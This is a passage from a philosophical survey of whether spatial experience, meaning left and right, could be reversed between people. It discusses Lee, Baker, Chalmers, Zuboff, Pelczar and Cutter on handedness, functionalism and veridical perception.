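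Simon's abilities don't settle whether he experiences left and right differently. He walks in the correct direction to a cup on either side, which suggests that he does. But the relationist can reply that, for Simon, walking to a cup on the left and walking to one on the right are mirror images of a single event, so there is no difference in behaviour to explain. Simon can't say which side the cup is on, but this doesn't show much either. Children take a long time to learn the words "left" and "right", and we don't conclude that the two sides look the same to them before then.

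The relationist's position is harder to defend when Simon sees two signs in a row. If we show him "MIT" and then "TIM", he can tell that the second sign is different, and he will say that it looks different. If the relationist says that Simon is wrong and that neither experience has an orientation, we have to worry that we are wrong about our own experience in the same way. But if the relationist says that the second experience does have an orientation, it seems strange to deny that the first one did, especially since it isn't clear when the first experience ended.

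Perhaps the first sign leaves a trace in Simon's brain, and the second looks different because his brain compares it with the trace. The orientation of experience would then depend on memory. Lee gives three reasons to doubt this:

- A baby or a person with amnesia would presumably have different experiences of a scene and its mirror image.
- The visual processing that gives a scene its basic layout seems to work from the eyes inwards, without consulting memories.
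- If orientation depends on memory, a person's earliest experiences had none, and it is hard to see how memories of them could give orientation to later ones.

Relying on memory would also weaken Lee's conclusion about the mirror twin. If memories orient experience, her experience might flip as she gets used to print and to her house, and she might no longer see anything reversed by the time she behaves just as Tom does. Lee concedes this in a footnote. He considers the difficulty about successive signs a fairly forceful objection to the relationist view.

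### Lee's five options

Lee ends with five positions and claims that one of them must be true, though all of them are strange:

- **(I)** Absolute handedness either doesn't exist or doesn't affect experience, so a symmetrical person like Simon has the same experience of a scene and its mirror image.
- **(II)** Absolute handedness exists and affects experience.
- **(III)** Nobody who sees accurately ever has different experiences of a scene and its mirror image.
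- **(IV)** Experience does not supervene on the physical world.
- **(V)** There is no fact about whether experiences are the same or different when they belong to different people, different possible worlds or different times.

Lee rejects option III because it denies something obvious about how things look. Option IV probably doesn't help, because even if experience is not physical, the laws of nature may still tie it to physical causes, and the same arguments would then apply to those causes. He considers option V a last resort. That leaves options I and II, and he does not choose between them.

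### Do lopsided laws of nature make handedness absolute?

Baker argues that physics gives good reason to reject option II. He starts from a principle that goes back to Leibniz. If we imagine everything in the universe five inches further along, with all the distances between things unchanged, we are only describing the same possibility again. Baker applies the principle to reflections too. On his view, a complete mirror image of the universe is the same universe under another description, because there is no absolute handedness to distinguish the two.

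One reason to accept Leibniz's principle comes from general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Suppose there were facts about which point of space each thing occupies, beyond the facts about how far apart things are. The theory would often fail to determine these further facts, even given the complete state of the world at an earlier time, and no observation could reveal them. We lose little by giving them up, and doing so removes the problem. We can still believe that space exists, since many people who believe in points of space also accept the principle.

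However, a well-known experiment from the 1950s is evidence on the other side. The physicist Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues studied the radioactive decay of cobalt-60. Its atoms have a property called spin, which we can picture as turning around an axis, and they emit more electrons towards one end of the axis than the other. In a mirror held alongside the axis, the atoms appear to turn the opposite way but still emit more electrons towards the same end. Real atoms that turn the opposite way emit more electrons towards the other end, so the mirror shows something that doesn't happen. Physicists call this *parity violation*. *Chirality Through Classical Physics* (2020) concludes that left and right can be told apart "in an absolute sense".

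Lee also takes results like this as evidence for absolutism. A law that treats left and right differently would seem to have to refer to an absolute property. Otherwise it would have to distinguish them by comparison with a particular object, and we don't expect fundamental laws to refer to particular objects.

Baker replies that physicists decide which atoms to call right-handed only by convention. They curl the fingers of a right hand in the direction of the spin and treat the thumb as pointing along the axis. If they used the left hand instead, all the labels would swap and every measurement would stay the same. The experiments do establish that decays which produce electrons have the opposite handedness from decays which produce positrons, the electron's antimatter counterpart.

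We can state this without saying which kind is really left-handed. All the decays that produce electrons match each other, and none of them matches the decays that produce positrons. "Right" is our word for whichever kind matches the first decay in history, which produced an electron in Baker's example. All of this would remain true if we reflected the whole universe, including the hands that physicists use to explain "right". If all the gloves in the universe matched each other, that would be striking, but it wouldn't show that they were all left gloves in some absolute sense.

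Pooley (2001), in *Handedness, parity violation, and the reality of space*, agrees that relationists can account for parity violation, but argues that they must accept non-locality to give this answer. This is because, if no atom has a handedness of its own, a law that makes decays match each other must relate each decay to others that may be very far away.

Lopsided laws may also make an exact mirror copy of a person physically impossible, which is a separate problem for the thought experiments. Lee responds by moving his cases to universes with symmetrical laws. Cutter thinks an approximate mirror image would be enough, on the seemingly reasonable assumption that experience doesn't depend on trivial microscopic differences.

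### Baker's more capable Simon

Baker therefore accepts option I, but he thinks it shows less about our brains than Lee supposed. Simon can't have an experience from which he could *reliably* tell whether the sign reads "MIT" or "TIM". Perhaps he could still have our usual experience of "MIT" whichever sign was in front of him. His experience would then have an orientation, but he couldn't learn the sign's orientation from it.

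Reliability doesn't require a lopsided brain either, since Triangle Man's lopsided eyes send his symmetrical brain a different signal for each sign. Relationism implies only that a reliable perceiver of left and right must be lopsided somewhere, in a way that connects the surroundings to the brain. Someone completely symmetrical would have to build instruments to learn about handedness, as we do to learn about radio waves.

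This makes Lee's armchair discovery less impressive, because we would need to know that our experience of left and right is reliable before we could conclude anything about our bodies. But it is hard to see why unreliable Simon would have the "MIT" experience rather than the "TIM" one. If we reflected the whole situation, anything about him that favoured "MIT" would favour "TIM" just as much, and a relationist doesn't count the reflection as a physical change. So either it is a brute fact that Simon has one experience rather than the other, or the experiences differ less than they seem to.

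### Chalmers's four theses

Chalmers takes the second of these possibilities seriously and extends it to everyone. He calls the sort of experience we normally have of things on our left "leftish" and the sort we have of things on our right "rightish". The two clearly differ, but he asks whether each has its own character, as the experiences of red and green seem to, or whether they are simply opposite directions in experience.

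His test is to reverse a person's *total* experience. We imagine someone whose visual field is the mirror image of yours, and we also reverse how her body feels, which hand is skilled, which way she reads and everything she remembers. If she would still have a different experience from yours, then leftish and rightish experiences differ in a way that goes beyond their relation to each other. Chalmers argues that the following four theses can't all be true:

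1. *Experience has an absolute handedness.* A total experience and its complete mirror image are different experiences.
2. *Physical handedness is relational.* A complete mirror image of the universe is the same physical universe.
3. *Experience supervenes on the physical.* Two universes that are physically the same contain the same experiences.
4. *Orientation in experience depends on physical orientation.* If we reverse the physical world, we reverse the experiences in it.

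Suppose that Simon lives in a symmetrical universe and that a random quantum event produces a flash on one side of him. We now reflect the whole situation. Thesis 4 implies that his experience is reversed, and thesis 1 implies that this makes it a different experience. But nothing physical has changed, according to thesis 2, so thesis 3 implies that his experience can't have changed.

Chalmers tentatively rejects thesis 1. Rejecting thesis 2 would mean accepting a view that most philosophers of physics have given up. He already rejects the view that experience is physical, but he thinks laws of nature connect experience to the physical world, so a similar argument still applies in a universe with symmetrical laws. It would also be hard to reject thesis 1 for Simon and keep it for ourselves. As Simon accumulates memories and habits, his brain could become as lopsided as ours, and Chalmers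 sees no reason why Simon's experience would still lack something that ours has.

Many people will feel that a room and its mirror image look different for reasons other than memories or habits. Chalmers thinks this feeling is weak, and much weaker than the corresponding feeling about red and green. A mirrored version of your street would seem strange, and playing tennis with your other hand would feel different. But if your reading habits, memories and skilled hand were also reversed, it isn't obvious that any difference would remain.

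Chalmers treats the two successive signs similarly, using flashes. If Simon sees a flash on one side and then one on the other, the second seems to be on a different side from the one he remembers. Even if he remembers nothing, both flashes may belong to one continuous stream of experience in which they are on opposite sides. The stream would have felt the same if the flashes had come in the opposite order. If Simon forgets the first flash and loses consciousness before the second, Chalmers is prepared to say that the two experiences are exactly alike. He thinks this is no odder than what relationism already implies, that a flash on Simon's left and one on his right would be the same physical event.

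If Chalmers is right, we should read "reversed" in the table more cautiously. When the mirror twin first opens her eyes, her experience differs from Tom's because the room doesn't fit her memories. The difference disappears as she learns to read and gets used to the room. Nora has never had memories that don't fit what she sees. Her total experience is the mirror image of the one Tom would have had if he had grown up left-handed. On Chalmers's view, those two experiences are the same, so nothing about Nora's is reversed.

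Chalmers presents Lee as an opponent who assumes thesis 1 and argues from it that physical handedness is absolute. This doesn't fit Lee's conclusion, which leaves both options I and II open. Lee also spends several pages arguing against the idea that absolute handedness affects experience, and Baker reads him as endorsing neither side. But Chalmers is right that Lee relies on something close to thesis 1. Lee expects the twin's experience to stay reversed after she has adapted to everything around her, and he doesn't seriously consider that nothing might then be left to reverse. Here Chalmers has found a way to hold option I that avoids much of its strangeness, because Simon's experience can have two sides, as ours does, without either side having a special character of its own.

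### Perhaps there is no answer

Option V is also compatible with denying that Nora's experience is reversed, but for a different reason. Lee, following Sydney Shoemaker, calls this option the *Frege-Schlick view*, after the philosophers Gottlob Frege and Moritz Schlick. The idea behind it is that two experiences are alike because the person who has them would classify them as alike. Nobody has both Tom's experiences and Nora's, so nobody can classify them together. Lee replies that everyday examples show we can compare different people's experiences, though he acknowledges that some philosophers disagree.

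Chalmers considers a milder version, which allows comparisons within one person's life but not between people. He imagines two nearly symmetrical people, each of whom sees a red flash on one side and nothing else. We can call them Ann and Bea. There are three main views about how their experiences compare:

- If leftish and rightish experiences each have a character of their own, Ann's experience would have been different with the flash on her other side, and exactly one of her two possible experiences matches Bea's.
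- If they differ only relationally, Ann's experience would have been the same on either side, and it matches Bea's.
- On the Frege-Schlick view, Ann's two possible experiences differ from each other, but there is no fact about which of them matches Bea's.

To make the last two views easier to accept, Chalmers describes creatures with two completely separate visual fields that are alike in every way. If two of these creatures each see a flash in one field, we can't sensibly ask whether the flashes are in the same field, because nothing pairs one creature's fields with the other's. He thinks left and right may be like this for us. He prefers the relational view overall but says the Frege-Schlick view also deserves attention. If the Frege-Schlick view is correct, Nora can truly say that a ball on her left looks different from a ball on her right, but it is neither true nor false that a ball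 on her left looks to her the way a ball on the right looks to Tom.

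## Can two minds with the same functional organisation differ in spatial layout?

Functionalists differ over which causes and effects count, and this determines whether Nora or the person with the mirrored brain is a problem for their view. When a ball on Tom's left puts his brain into a certain state, the state's *short-arm functional role* consists of its causes and effects inside his head: the incoming signals that produce it, the other brain states it leads to, and the commands that leave along the motor nerves. Its *long-arm functional role* extends into the world, from the ball on the left to the left hand that catches it. Short-arm functionalists think that short-arm roles determine what an experience is like, while long-arm functionalists think this depends on what the state is connected to in the world.

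### What each case keeps the same

We can call the person in the mirrored-brain case Mira. Each of her cells has the same role as its counterpart in Tom, both inside the head and in relation to the world, and only the positions of the parts differ. Functionalists of both kinds therefore have to say that things look the same to Mira as they do to Tom.

People who think experience depends on the brain's physical arrangement can hold that Mira's experience is reversed, but many of them have no reason to. The distances and connections among her cells are the same as in Tom's brain, so her experience could be reversed only if it also depends on which way round the arrangement is.

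Nora's case separates the short-arm role from the long-arm role. A ball on her left puts her brain into the state that a ball on the right produces in Tom. If the state's short-arm role is also the same, a short-arm functionalist has to say that the ball looks to her the way a ball on the right looks to Tom. Someone who judges by physical arrangement will agree, because the two brains are arranged alike. But Nora's state comes from a ball on the left and leads to a catch with the left hand, as does the state that a ball on the left produces in Tom. A long-arm functionalist can therefore say that a ball on the left looks the same to both.

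This state leads Nora to say "left" and Tom to say "right", which complicates the comparison. For their short-arm roles to match exactly, Tom would need to have grown up in a mirror image of Nora's surroundings, among people who called his right side "left". Block (1990) uses a similar device for colour in *Inverted Earth*. He imagines a place where the colours of things and the words for them are both inverted, and argues that it makes a better case than the ordinary inverted spectrum.

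A perfectly symmetrical brain would raise a different problem. If its inner steps were the same on both sides, the states produced by a ball on the left and a ball on the right would have matching short-arm roles, so those roles couldn't make one an experience of the left and the other of the right. A short-arm functionalist would have to say that the two experiences differ only in being opposites, as Chalmers suspects they do. Real brains are lopsided enough that this problem doesn't arise. In Tom, for example, one state leads to a catch with his skilled hand and the other doesn't.

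### Does it matter what a brain is connected to?

In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar describes a sane man, Joe. Surgeons disconnect Joe's brain from his body and reconnect it differently, so that he behaves as an insane person would. Pelczar concludes that Joe is still sane, because his brain has not changed in any relevant way. Pelczar also considers completely paralysed people and a brain kept alive in a vat. Neither moves a body, yet it would be strange to deny that such a brain has thoughts if it is exactly like yours.

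These cases count against the simplest long-arm view, on which a state's present links to the world determine what kind of state it is. David Lewis proposed a more careful view, on which we classify a person's state by what states of that kind *normally* do in that person's population. On this view, a paralysed man can be in pain because his brain is in the state that normally makes people wince and cry out.

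If we extend Lewis's proposal to Nora, it has the odd result that how things look to her depends on how surgeons or genes have wired other people. She lives among people whose nerves don't cross, and in them her brain state normally goes with a ball on the right. So the ball on her left should look to her as if it were on the right, which is what a short-arm functionalist would say. If everyone's nerves crossed, the same state would be an experience of a ball on the left. Pelczar objects to Lewis that a person could, in principle, come into existence through a chance arrangement of atoms. That person would be the only member of his population, so his own wiring, however strange, would again settle what his states were.

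Pelczar's solution is to consider only the brain. On his view, a person's thoughts depend on how the states of the brain's output cells depend on earlier states of its input cells, whatever the brain is attached to. He thinks laws of nature tie conscious experience to the same properties of the brain. He doesn't discuss left and right, but his view implies that Nora experiences a ball on her left the way someone with the same brain but uncrossed nerves would experience a ball on their right.

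Joe's case gives only limited support to this conclusion. His sanity plausibly doesn't depend on which nerve goes to which muscle. But being on the left is a relation between a ball and a body, so it is less surprising if experiencing the ball as on the left depends on how the brain is connected to the body. A long-arm functionalist can agree with Pelczar about sanity and still disagree with him about Nora.

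### Scattering the brain

The two kinds of functionalist agree about Mira. Their opponents here think the handedness of a brain affects experience, and Block and Zuboff's radio-linked brain is an argument against that view. It is hard to see how scattering Tom's cells and linking them by radio could change what he experiences, if each cell still fires when it otherwise would have. If we do the same to Mira and lay her cells out in the same pattern, the two systems are alike, so their experiences should be alike too. If scattering the cells changed neither person's experience, Tom and Mira must have had the same experience to begin with.

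As Lee admits, Block designed his original example to provoke the opposite intuition. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, describes it as a case in which the population of China takes on the functional organisation of a brain. He notes that many people find it bizarre to suppose this would produce a mind, but answers that it seems just as odd for a hundred billion neurons to produce one, yet they do. Intuitions about scattered brains are therefore weak evidence on either side.

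Lee offers a different reply on behalf of someone who thinks handedness matters. Suppose we write a complete description of the universe and then replace the name of every property and relation except causation with a blank. The description now records only that something causes something else, which causes something further, and so on. If we blanked out causation too, we wouldn't think the description was enough to determine who is experiencing what, so we need a reason to think that causation is special. A computer simulation of the universe could fit the same description without containing the same arrangement of things in space, and it isn't obvious that running it would produce real experiences.

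A scattered brain is a smaller version of the same problem. It shares a causal pattern with an ordinary brain only at the level of cells, because the particles inside and between the cells behave quite differently. It still has a body, so we can describe its inputs and outputs in more than causal terms. Lee doubts that these differences matter enough, and thinks that if we are unsure whether causal structure is sufficient for a universe, we should probably be just as unsure about a brain.

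This reply allows that spatial arrangement could matter, but it gives no reason to think handedness does. Someone could insist that cells have to be close together to produce an experience, so Tom's experience would fade as we scattered his brain. But Mira's cells are exactly as close together as Tom's, so this requirement gives no reason to think her experience differs from his.

### A switch between two circuits

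Chalmers defends what he calls *organisational invariance*, the principle that two systems with the same functional organisation have the same experiences when they are in corresponding states. The description of that organisation must be fine enough to determine how the systems would behave, and he expects that for a brain, a description at the level of single neurons is fine enough.

He argues for the principle by supposing it is false. In that case, a silicon system with his functional organisation could see blue where he sees red. We could turn his brain into that system by replacing a tenth of it at a time with chips that do the same jobs. Nobody could get from red to blue in ten unnoticeable steps, so at least one step must make a noticeable difference.

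We now install the chips for that step in his head as a backup circuit, with a switch that transfers control between the chips and the neurons they copy. As someone flips the switch back and forth, the apple on his desk looks blue to him, then red, then blue again. But his organisation is the same throughout, so he isn't disposed to exclaim or even pay closer attention. Chalmers calls these *dancing qualia* ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experience). He finds it extremely implausible that a rational person paying attention could miss such a change, so he concludes that a brain's organisation determines its experiences.

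He doesn't apply the argument to mirrored circuits, but we can adapt it. Suppose a ball 30 degrees to the left looks to Mira as if it were 30 degrees to the right. We turn Tom's brain into hers by replacing a tenth of it at a time with its mirror image, taking matching regions from both sides and connecting each new cell to the partners of the cell it replaces. The ball's apparent position has to move 60 degrees in ten steps, so at least one step moves it by 6 degrees or more, roughly the width of three fingers at arm's length. We install the mirrored circuit for that step alongside the original and switch back and forth between the two while Tom watches the ball. The ball jumps to and fro in his experience, but he keeps pointing at the same place and says it hasn't moved.

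This version also applies to relationists, who deny that a whole brain and its mirror image differ physically. When we mirror one tenth of Tom's brain, that part no longer matches the rest, and even a relationist counts this as a physical difference. A relationist who thinks that such mismatches affect experience would have to say that Tom's experience changes during the first few steps and is back to normal after the last one. The switch would then produce unnoticed jumps in experience, even though Mira sees exactly as Tom does.

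Chalmers acknowledges gaps in his argument. It doesn't rule out differences too small to notice, or unattended differences at the edge of vision, though he thinks it would be arbitrary if only these depended on what a brain was made of. It also doesn't test whether experience depends on a person's distant past, because a switch can't change the past. And it supports only a law of nature, because he allows that dancing qualia are logically possible. In the adapted version, a believer in absolute handedness could therefore say that Mira's experience might have been reversed if the laws of nature had been different.

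### Would the subject notice?

Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998), in *Let's Dance!*, object that a person's experience can change without the person experiencing the change. In their version, a man named Bob sees an apple as red when he uses his own visual cortex and as blue when he uses a silicon copy. To notice the difference, he has to remember how the apple looked a moment ago. They argue that the brain remembers how things looked by reactivating some of the machinery it uses to see them. After the switch, this machinery is silicon, so Bob both sees the apple as blue and remembers it as blue, and has no difference to notice. They accept that it would be very implausible for someone's colours to dance unnoticed, but deny that Chalmers has shown that anyone in the example experiences a dance.

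The same objection applies to the mirrored circuit. If Tom uses the circuit to remember where the ball was, he will remember it being where it now seems to be. But Tom can also hold the ball in his left hand. If the switch affects only vision, the ball now looks to be in one place while the hand holding it feels as if it is in another. He can compare the two without relying on memory because he experiences them at the same time, yet he would say that they agreed. Someone could avoid this conflict by supposing that the switched circuit sets the layout of all the senses together, but the objection from memory would then apply again.

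In *What Is a Mind?*, Zuboff also uses a comparison within a single moment, which again avoids the objection from memory. He imagines that a surgeon secretly replaces the left half of your visual cortex, which deals with the right side of your visual field. The replacement, a gadget of wires and transistors, affects the rest of your brain just as the old half would have. All the next day, you would speak and act as if things looked the same on both sides. Zuboff thinks it is absurd that half of this page could look radically different to you while you went on treating the two halves as alike.

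Zuboff argues that the gadget couldn't swap experiences unnoticed, because the swap would have to include everything you remember and imagine, as well as the other side of your vision, and the gadget affects none of these. This doesn't directly rule out a reversal in Mira, because her whole brain is mirrored. But Zuboff also argues that if experience depends on a property with no effect on function, it must be possible to change that property in only part of the brain. If mirroring the half of Tom's visual cortex that deals with his right side reverses what he sees there, a lamp on his right should look as if it is on his left, among the things already there. Yet he would still reach for everything in its proper place without hesitating.

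Zuboff raises an objection to his own argument. Damage between the visual cortex and the speech centre can leave a patient who sincerely says he is blind but uses vision to move around. If so, perhaps a person could also act as if both sides looked alike when they didn't. Zuboff replies that two functions conflict in the patient, whereas in the gadget case a function would conflict with the experience it was based on. He considers this a contradiction, but an opponent who thinks experience can change without affecting function won't agree. Chalmers's claim is easier to defend because he argues only that such a mismatch would be very surprising.

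Zuboff's own explanation of experience uses the example of a line drawing of a transparent cube, which can seem to point in either of two directions. Most people can make it switch at will. Zuboff suggests that the change in how it looks is just a change in how you are ready to respond, such as which face you would trace as the front. If this is right, a ball looks to be on the left because you are ready to treat it as being there, and it looks the same to Mira and Tom because they are ready to do the same things. For Nora, we still have to decide whether "ready to reach left" refers to a command in the brain or to where the hand goes.

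The arguments also differ in how closely the replacement copies the brain. Chalmers's chips copy every neuron, but Zuboff's gadget copies only the effects of half the visual cortex on the rest of the brain. Pelczar gives a similar argument in which a vast set of spreadsheets replaces the visual cortex, and concludes that a brain's internal wiring doesn't matter as long as its inputs lead to the same outputs. Someone who thinks the internal wiring matters, as supporters of integrated information theory do, will reject Zuboff's and Pelczar's arguments but can still agree that Mira sees as Tom does, because her brain matches his cell by cell.

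### What could a report show?

Nora says that the ball looks to be on her left. She would say this whether it looked to her as it looks to Tom or everything looked reversed to her, because the rewiring was designed to preserve her behaviour, including her speech. Her report is equally probable on both hypotheses, so it should not make anyone more confident of either. Drawings, pointing and the most careful answers to a psychologist's questions are no better as evidence. Chalmers says there would be no point in performing his own experiment, since we already know that he would report a constant red.

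Perhaps Nora could know privately what she can't communicate, a possibility Pelczar considers for beliefs. Suppose surgeons alter a part of your brain that normally changes when you change your mind, and also alter its connections so that nothing else in the brain is affected. You would say the same things whether or not your belief had changed. Even if you somehow had a private impression of a change, Pelczar would not trust it. He compares it to a dashboard gauge connected to a thermometer that has come loose from the engine. He doesn't extend this doubt to obvious changes in how things look, which he thinks a sane and sober person could hardly fail to notice.

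A change within one person's life might tell us more, because that person can compare before and after. Suppose we fit Tom with a switch that crosses all his sensory and motor nerves, and flip it while he watches a ball on his left. As with the overnight crossing, he says the ball is on his right, but now he is startled because it seems to have jumped there. His report is evidence against any long-arm view that counts only present links to the world. On such a view, the ball still looks to be on his left immediately after we flip the switch, so he must be wrong about how it looks. A long-arm functionalist can avoid this by saying that a state's links count only after they have been in place for some time, and that a lifetime, as in Nora's case, is long enough.

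Tom can report this because the switch changes his nerves but not the brain he remembers with. If we also replaced his memories and habits of speech with their mirror images, he would notice nothing, and his silence would be no more informative than Nora's.

Time has a similar effect. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Inverted Spectrum* (Schoettle, 2009) recounts Sydney Shoemaker's story of Fred, whose colours invert. After adapting for thirty years, Fred behaves just as he did before and has forgotten that anything happened. If Tom lived with crossed nerves for thirty years, he too would stop saying that things were on the wrong side. He would say the same thing whether his experience had turned back, had stayed reversed while he got used to it, or had only ever been reversed in the sense that it didn't match his memories.

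Schoettle describes another case in which the memories survive. Every morning, aliens tamper with a man's optic nerves, inverting his colours one day and restoring them the next. After many years, blue and yellow no longer have different associations for him, and each day is otherwise exactly like the last. Every morning he says that the colours have switched again. Schoettle argues that the man is right every time, although he is in the same physical state as the morning before. Schoettle concludes that judgments of colour are fundamentally about which things match and which don't.

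We could do the same to Tom by flipping his switch every morning. Eventually he would say each day that everything had changed sides since yesterday, and his reports would be good evidence that the two layouts were opposites. But they wouldn't show which layout was like Nora's, and neither could his memory, because he has never had her experiences.

### Which functionalists are at risk?

If Mira's experience were reversed, that would refute both kinds of functionalism, even versions that describe the brain neuron by neuron. A finer description of how her brain cells are organised wouldn't save functionalism, because it wouldn't distinguish her from Tom. But the main reason to think her experience is reversed is the belief that absolute handedness affects experience, and anyone who holds that belief has to accept that a ball could jump about in front of an attentive person without the person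 noticing.

Nora's case threatens either short-arm or long-arm functionalism, depending on how the ball looks to her. If it looks to her as a ball on the left looks to Tom, short-arm functionalism is false, because one short-arm role goes with two different experiences. If it looks to her as a ball on the right looks to him, the claim that behaviour fixes spatial layout is false, and so is long-arm functionalism, at least when it identifies experiences only by their links to the world. Neither result refutes functionalists who count both the inner steps and the outer links, because on their description Nora and Tom are organised differently. These conclusions depend on a total experience and its mirror image being different experiences. If they aren't, as Chalmers suspects, short-arm and long-arm functionalists can both be right about Nora.

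## If someone's spatial experience were reversed, would it be mistaken?

Suppose that a ball on Nora's left looks to her the way a ball on the right looks to Tom. She need not have been wrong all her life about where things are, because two people's experiences can differ without either being mistaken. Similarly, one map can show water in blue and another can show hills in blue, and both can be accurate.

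Philosophers call what an experience represents its *content*, and call the experience *veridical* if things are as it represents them. Suppose a ball is on Nora's left, but her experience is like the one Tom has when a ball is on his right. Her experience might represent the ball as on her right, in which case she is mistaken. Or it might represent the ball as on her left, because that is where things normally are when she has experiences of this kind.

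### The newborn and Mirror Earth

The same question arises for Chalmers's newborn, who grows up with devices that reverse every sense and every movement. An adult who has just put on reversing lenses temporarily sees a cup on the wrong side, but Chalmers doubts that the newborn would be mistaken all its life. One reason is that evolution might have rewired our distant ancestors in the same way, which is less far-fetched than it sounds because the image on the retina is upside down. If rewiring from birth causes a lifelong illusion, perhaps we are all wrong about which side is which, and we have no easy way to rule this out.

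This argument is not conclusive, as Chalmers acknowledges. Some philosophers think we can know something without being able to rule out every way of being wrong. They could say that the newborn is mistaken and still claim to know their own left from right.

Chalmers's Mirror Earth is a cleaner case because the surroundings are reversed as well. When a tree stands on the right of someone there, her brain receives the signals that ours would receive from a tree on the left, so Chalmers thinks she has a leftish experience. He finds it very plausible that neither she nor we are under an illusion. Her leftish experiences represent things as being on what we call the right, and her word "left" refers to that side too.

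He explains this verdict with *left-right functionalism*, the view that a leftish experience represents whatever relation normally causes leftish experiences in the person who has it. This rules out a permanent left-right illusion, because an experience can't represent one side if its normal cause is on the other. If a ball on Nora's left has always given her a rightish experience, then her rightish experiences represent things as being on her left. Her experience is reversed compared with Tom's but just as accurate.

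### Do we experience leftness directly?

The main alternative is that we are aware of leftness itself, so any experience with a leftish character must represent something as being on the left. Chalmers calls this view *presentationalism* and distinguishes three versions, which have different implications for Mirror Earth.

| View | How a tree on her right looks to someone on Mirror Earth | Whose experience is mistaken? |
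|---|---|---|
| Left-right functionalism | as a tree on the left looks to us | nobody's |
| Internalist realism | as a tree on the left looks to us | most naturally, hers |
| Externalist realism | as a tree on the right looks to us | nobody's |
| Eliminativism | as a tree on the left looks to us | everybody's |

*Internalist realism* holds that a person's inner make-up determines what her experience is like, and that leftness is a real feature of the world that leftish experiences reveal. On this view, the woman on Mirror Earth is mistaken, because she has a leftish experience of a tree on her right. Chalmers objects that it would be a lucky accident if our experiences were the accurate ones. The view also seems to require left and right to have distinct natures that we could grasp, and they have no such natures if the handedness of physical things is only relational.

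According to *externalist realism*, the character of an experience depends on its normal cause outside the head, which avoids the accident. A tree on the right then gives people on Mirror Earth a rightish experience, although their brains are in the state that goes with leftish experiences in us. Chalmers considers someone who moves between the two planets. After the move, what her experiences represent might gradually become divided between left and right. On this view their character would have to become divided too, and it is hard to imagine an experience that is partly leftish and partly rightish. A defender could say that the character changes all at once, but then everything in her experience would change sides while her brain carried on as before.

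According to *eliminativism*, leftish experiences represent a special quality of leftness, but nothing has that quality. Chalmers calls it "Edenic", because things might have had it in the Garden of Eden but don't in the world that science describes. An obvious objection is that nothing would ever really be on our left. Chalmers softens the view by distinguishing perfect accuracy from ordinary accuracy. A leftish experience would be perfectly accurate only if something had Edenic leftness, but it is accurate by ordinary standards if its normal physical cause is present. This amounts to left-right functionalism about ordinary accuracy.

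Part of the case against these rivals depends on relationism about handedness, which Chalmers supports with physics but doesn't regard as certain. He therefore claims only to have good reason to reject permanent left-right illusions. He also allows for a more modest presentationalism, on which leftness and leftish experience are both merely relational, though the objections about lucky accidents and divided experiences would still apply to it.

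### Cutter's mirror planet

Cutter uses his own mirror planet, where nobody wears reversing devices, to argue that every account of left-right experience has to give up something attractive. Your counterpart there, called Twin, is your mirror image. On Chalmers's planet, people's brains have the same handedness as ours, so it is natural to suppose that their experiences match ours, but on Cutter's planet the claim that they match needs an argument.

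You are looking at a blank black screen when a flash appears on its left side. Twin sees a flash on the right side of hers. Cutter uses the word "left-flashy" for exactly what your experience is like. He argues that Twin's experience is left-flashy too, because if handedness is only relational, she doesn't differ from you in any way that could affect experience. Cutter then points out that this conflicts with three plausible claims:

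- *Symmetry.* Your experience and Twin's are either both veridical or both not.
- *Veridicality.* Your experience is veridical.
- *The phenomenology-content link.* A left-flashy experience is veridical only if there is a flash on the left of the person who has it.

If Twin's experience is left-flashy, the link implies that it is veridical only if there is a flash on her left. The flash is on her right, so she is mistaken. According to the second claim, you are not mistaken, so you and Twin differ in accuracy, which contradicts the first claim.

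Symmetry is very hard to deny. We can imagine that the whole universe is symmetrical about a plane trillions of light years away, with Earth on one side and the mirror planet on the other. If handedness is relational, you and Twin would then be alike in every physical respect, including your relations to everything else. It would be bizarre if one of you saw correctly and the other didn't. Cutter therefore thinks we have to give up either veridicality or the link.

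Cutter tentatively prefers to give up veridicality, using Chalmers's idea of Edenic qualities. On this view, you and Twin both experience an Edenic leftness that nothing has, although both experiences are accurate by ordinary standards. You and Twin can represent different sides in the ordinary sense even though you are alike in every respect. Cutter compares this to the word "Australian", which refers to people from Australia when you use it and to people from Twin Australia when Twin does. The larger drawback is that experience becomes less like a window on the world and more like a virtual-reality headset.

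The other option is to give up the link, as left-right functionalists do. This conflicts with *intentionalism*, the view that what an experience is like consists in what it represents. If Twin's left-flashy experience represents a flash on the right and yours represents one on the left, experiences with the same character can have different contents. Cutter thinks this is in some ways a better argument against intentionalism than Block's Inverted Earth argument. Block assumes that an experience stays the same as long as the brain does, and that what it represents depends on its normal cause. Many intentionalists reject one of these assumptions, but Cutter's argument relies on neither.

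Intentionalists can reject the link in other ways, such as by denying that a flash on your left differs in character from one on your right. Cutter takes this denial to follow from Chalmers's view, and he finds it introspectively incredible. It would also mean that if you wrongly believed a flash was on your left, your belief would be false but your experience could still be accurate. Cutter probably overstates what Chalmers is committed to, because Chalmers's claim is about *total* experiences. The two flashes could still differ for you because of your memories and your skilled hand.

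You might instead experience the flash only in relation to lopsided features of your body, such as being closer to the hand with your wedding ring than to the hand you write with. Twin, who wears her ring on the right, could then experience a flash on her right the same way you experience one on your left, and both of you would be accurate. Cutter replies that the two sides still look different when you hold your body as symmetrically as possible. Your brain and internal organs remain lopsided, but you aren't aware of the flash's relation to them.

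The intentionalist proposal that Cutter takes most seriously comes from Sydney Shoemaker's account of colour. On this proposal, a left-flashy experience represents the flash as having an *appearance property*, a disposition to cause leftish experiences in the person looking at it. Your flash has this disposition towards you and Twin's has it towards her, so both experiences are accurate. However, if one glove looks left-handed and another looks right-handed, we would expect an accurate experience to guarantee that the gloves are opposites. It isn't clear why two dispositions to cause experiences should guarantee this.

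Cutter concludes that either intentionalism is false or *spatial subjectivism* is true. Spatial subjectivism is the view that the spatial properties we are aware of in perception are illusory or depend on our minds. He is uncomfortable with this conclusion because he defended both intentionalism and the objectivity of spatial properties in earlier work.

The link matters in the same way for Nora. If it holds and she sees a ball on her left accurately, the ball must look to her as it looks to Tom. So anyone who accepts the link and thinks the ball looks rightish to her has to accept that she is mistaken, and perhaps that everyone else is too.

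### Twice the size

The philosopher Brad Thompson proposes a similar test for size in *The spatial content of experience* (2010). On his Doubled Earth, everything is like its counterpart on Earth but twice as big. When Oscar looks at a one-metre ruler on Earth, Doubled Oscar looks at one that is two metres long by our measure, and he also calls it "one metre".

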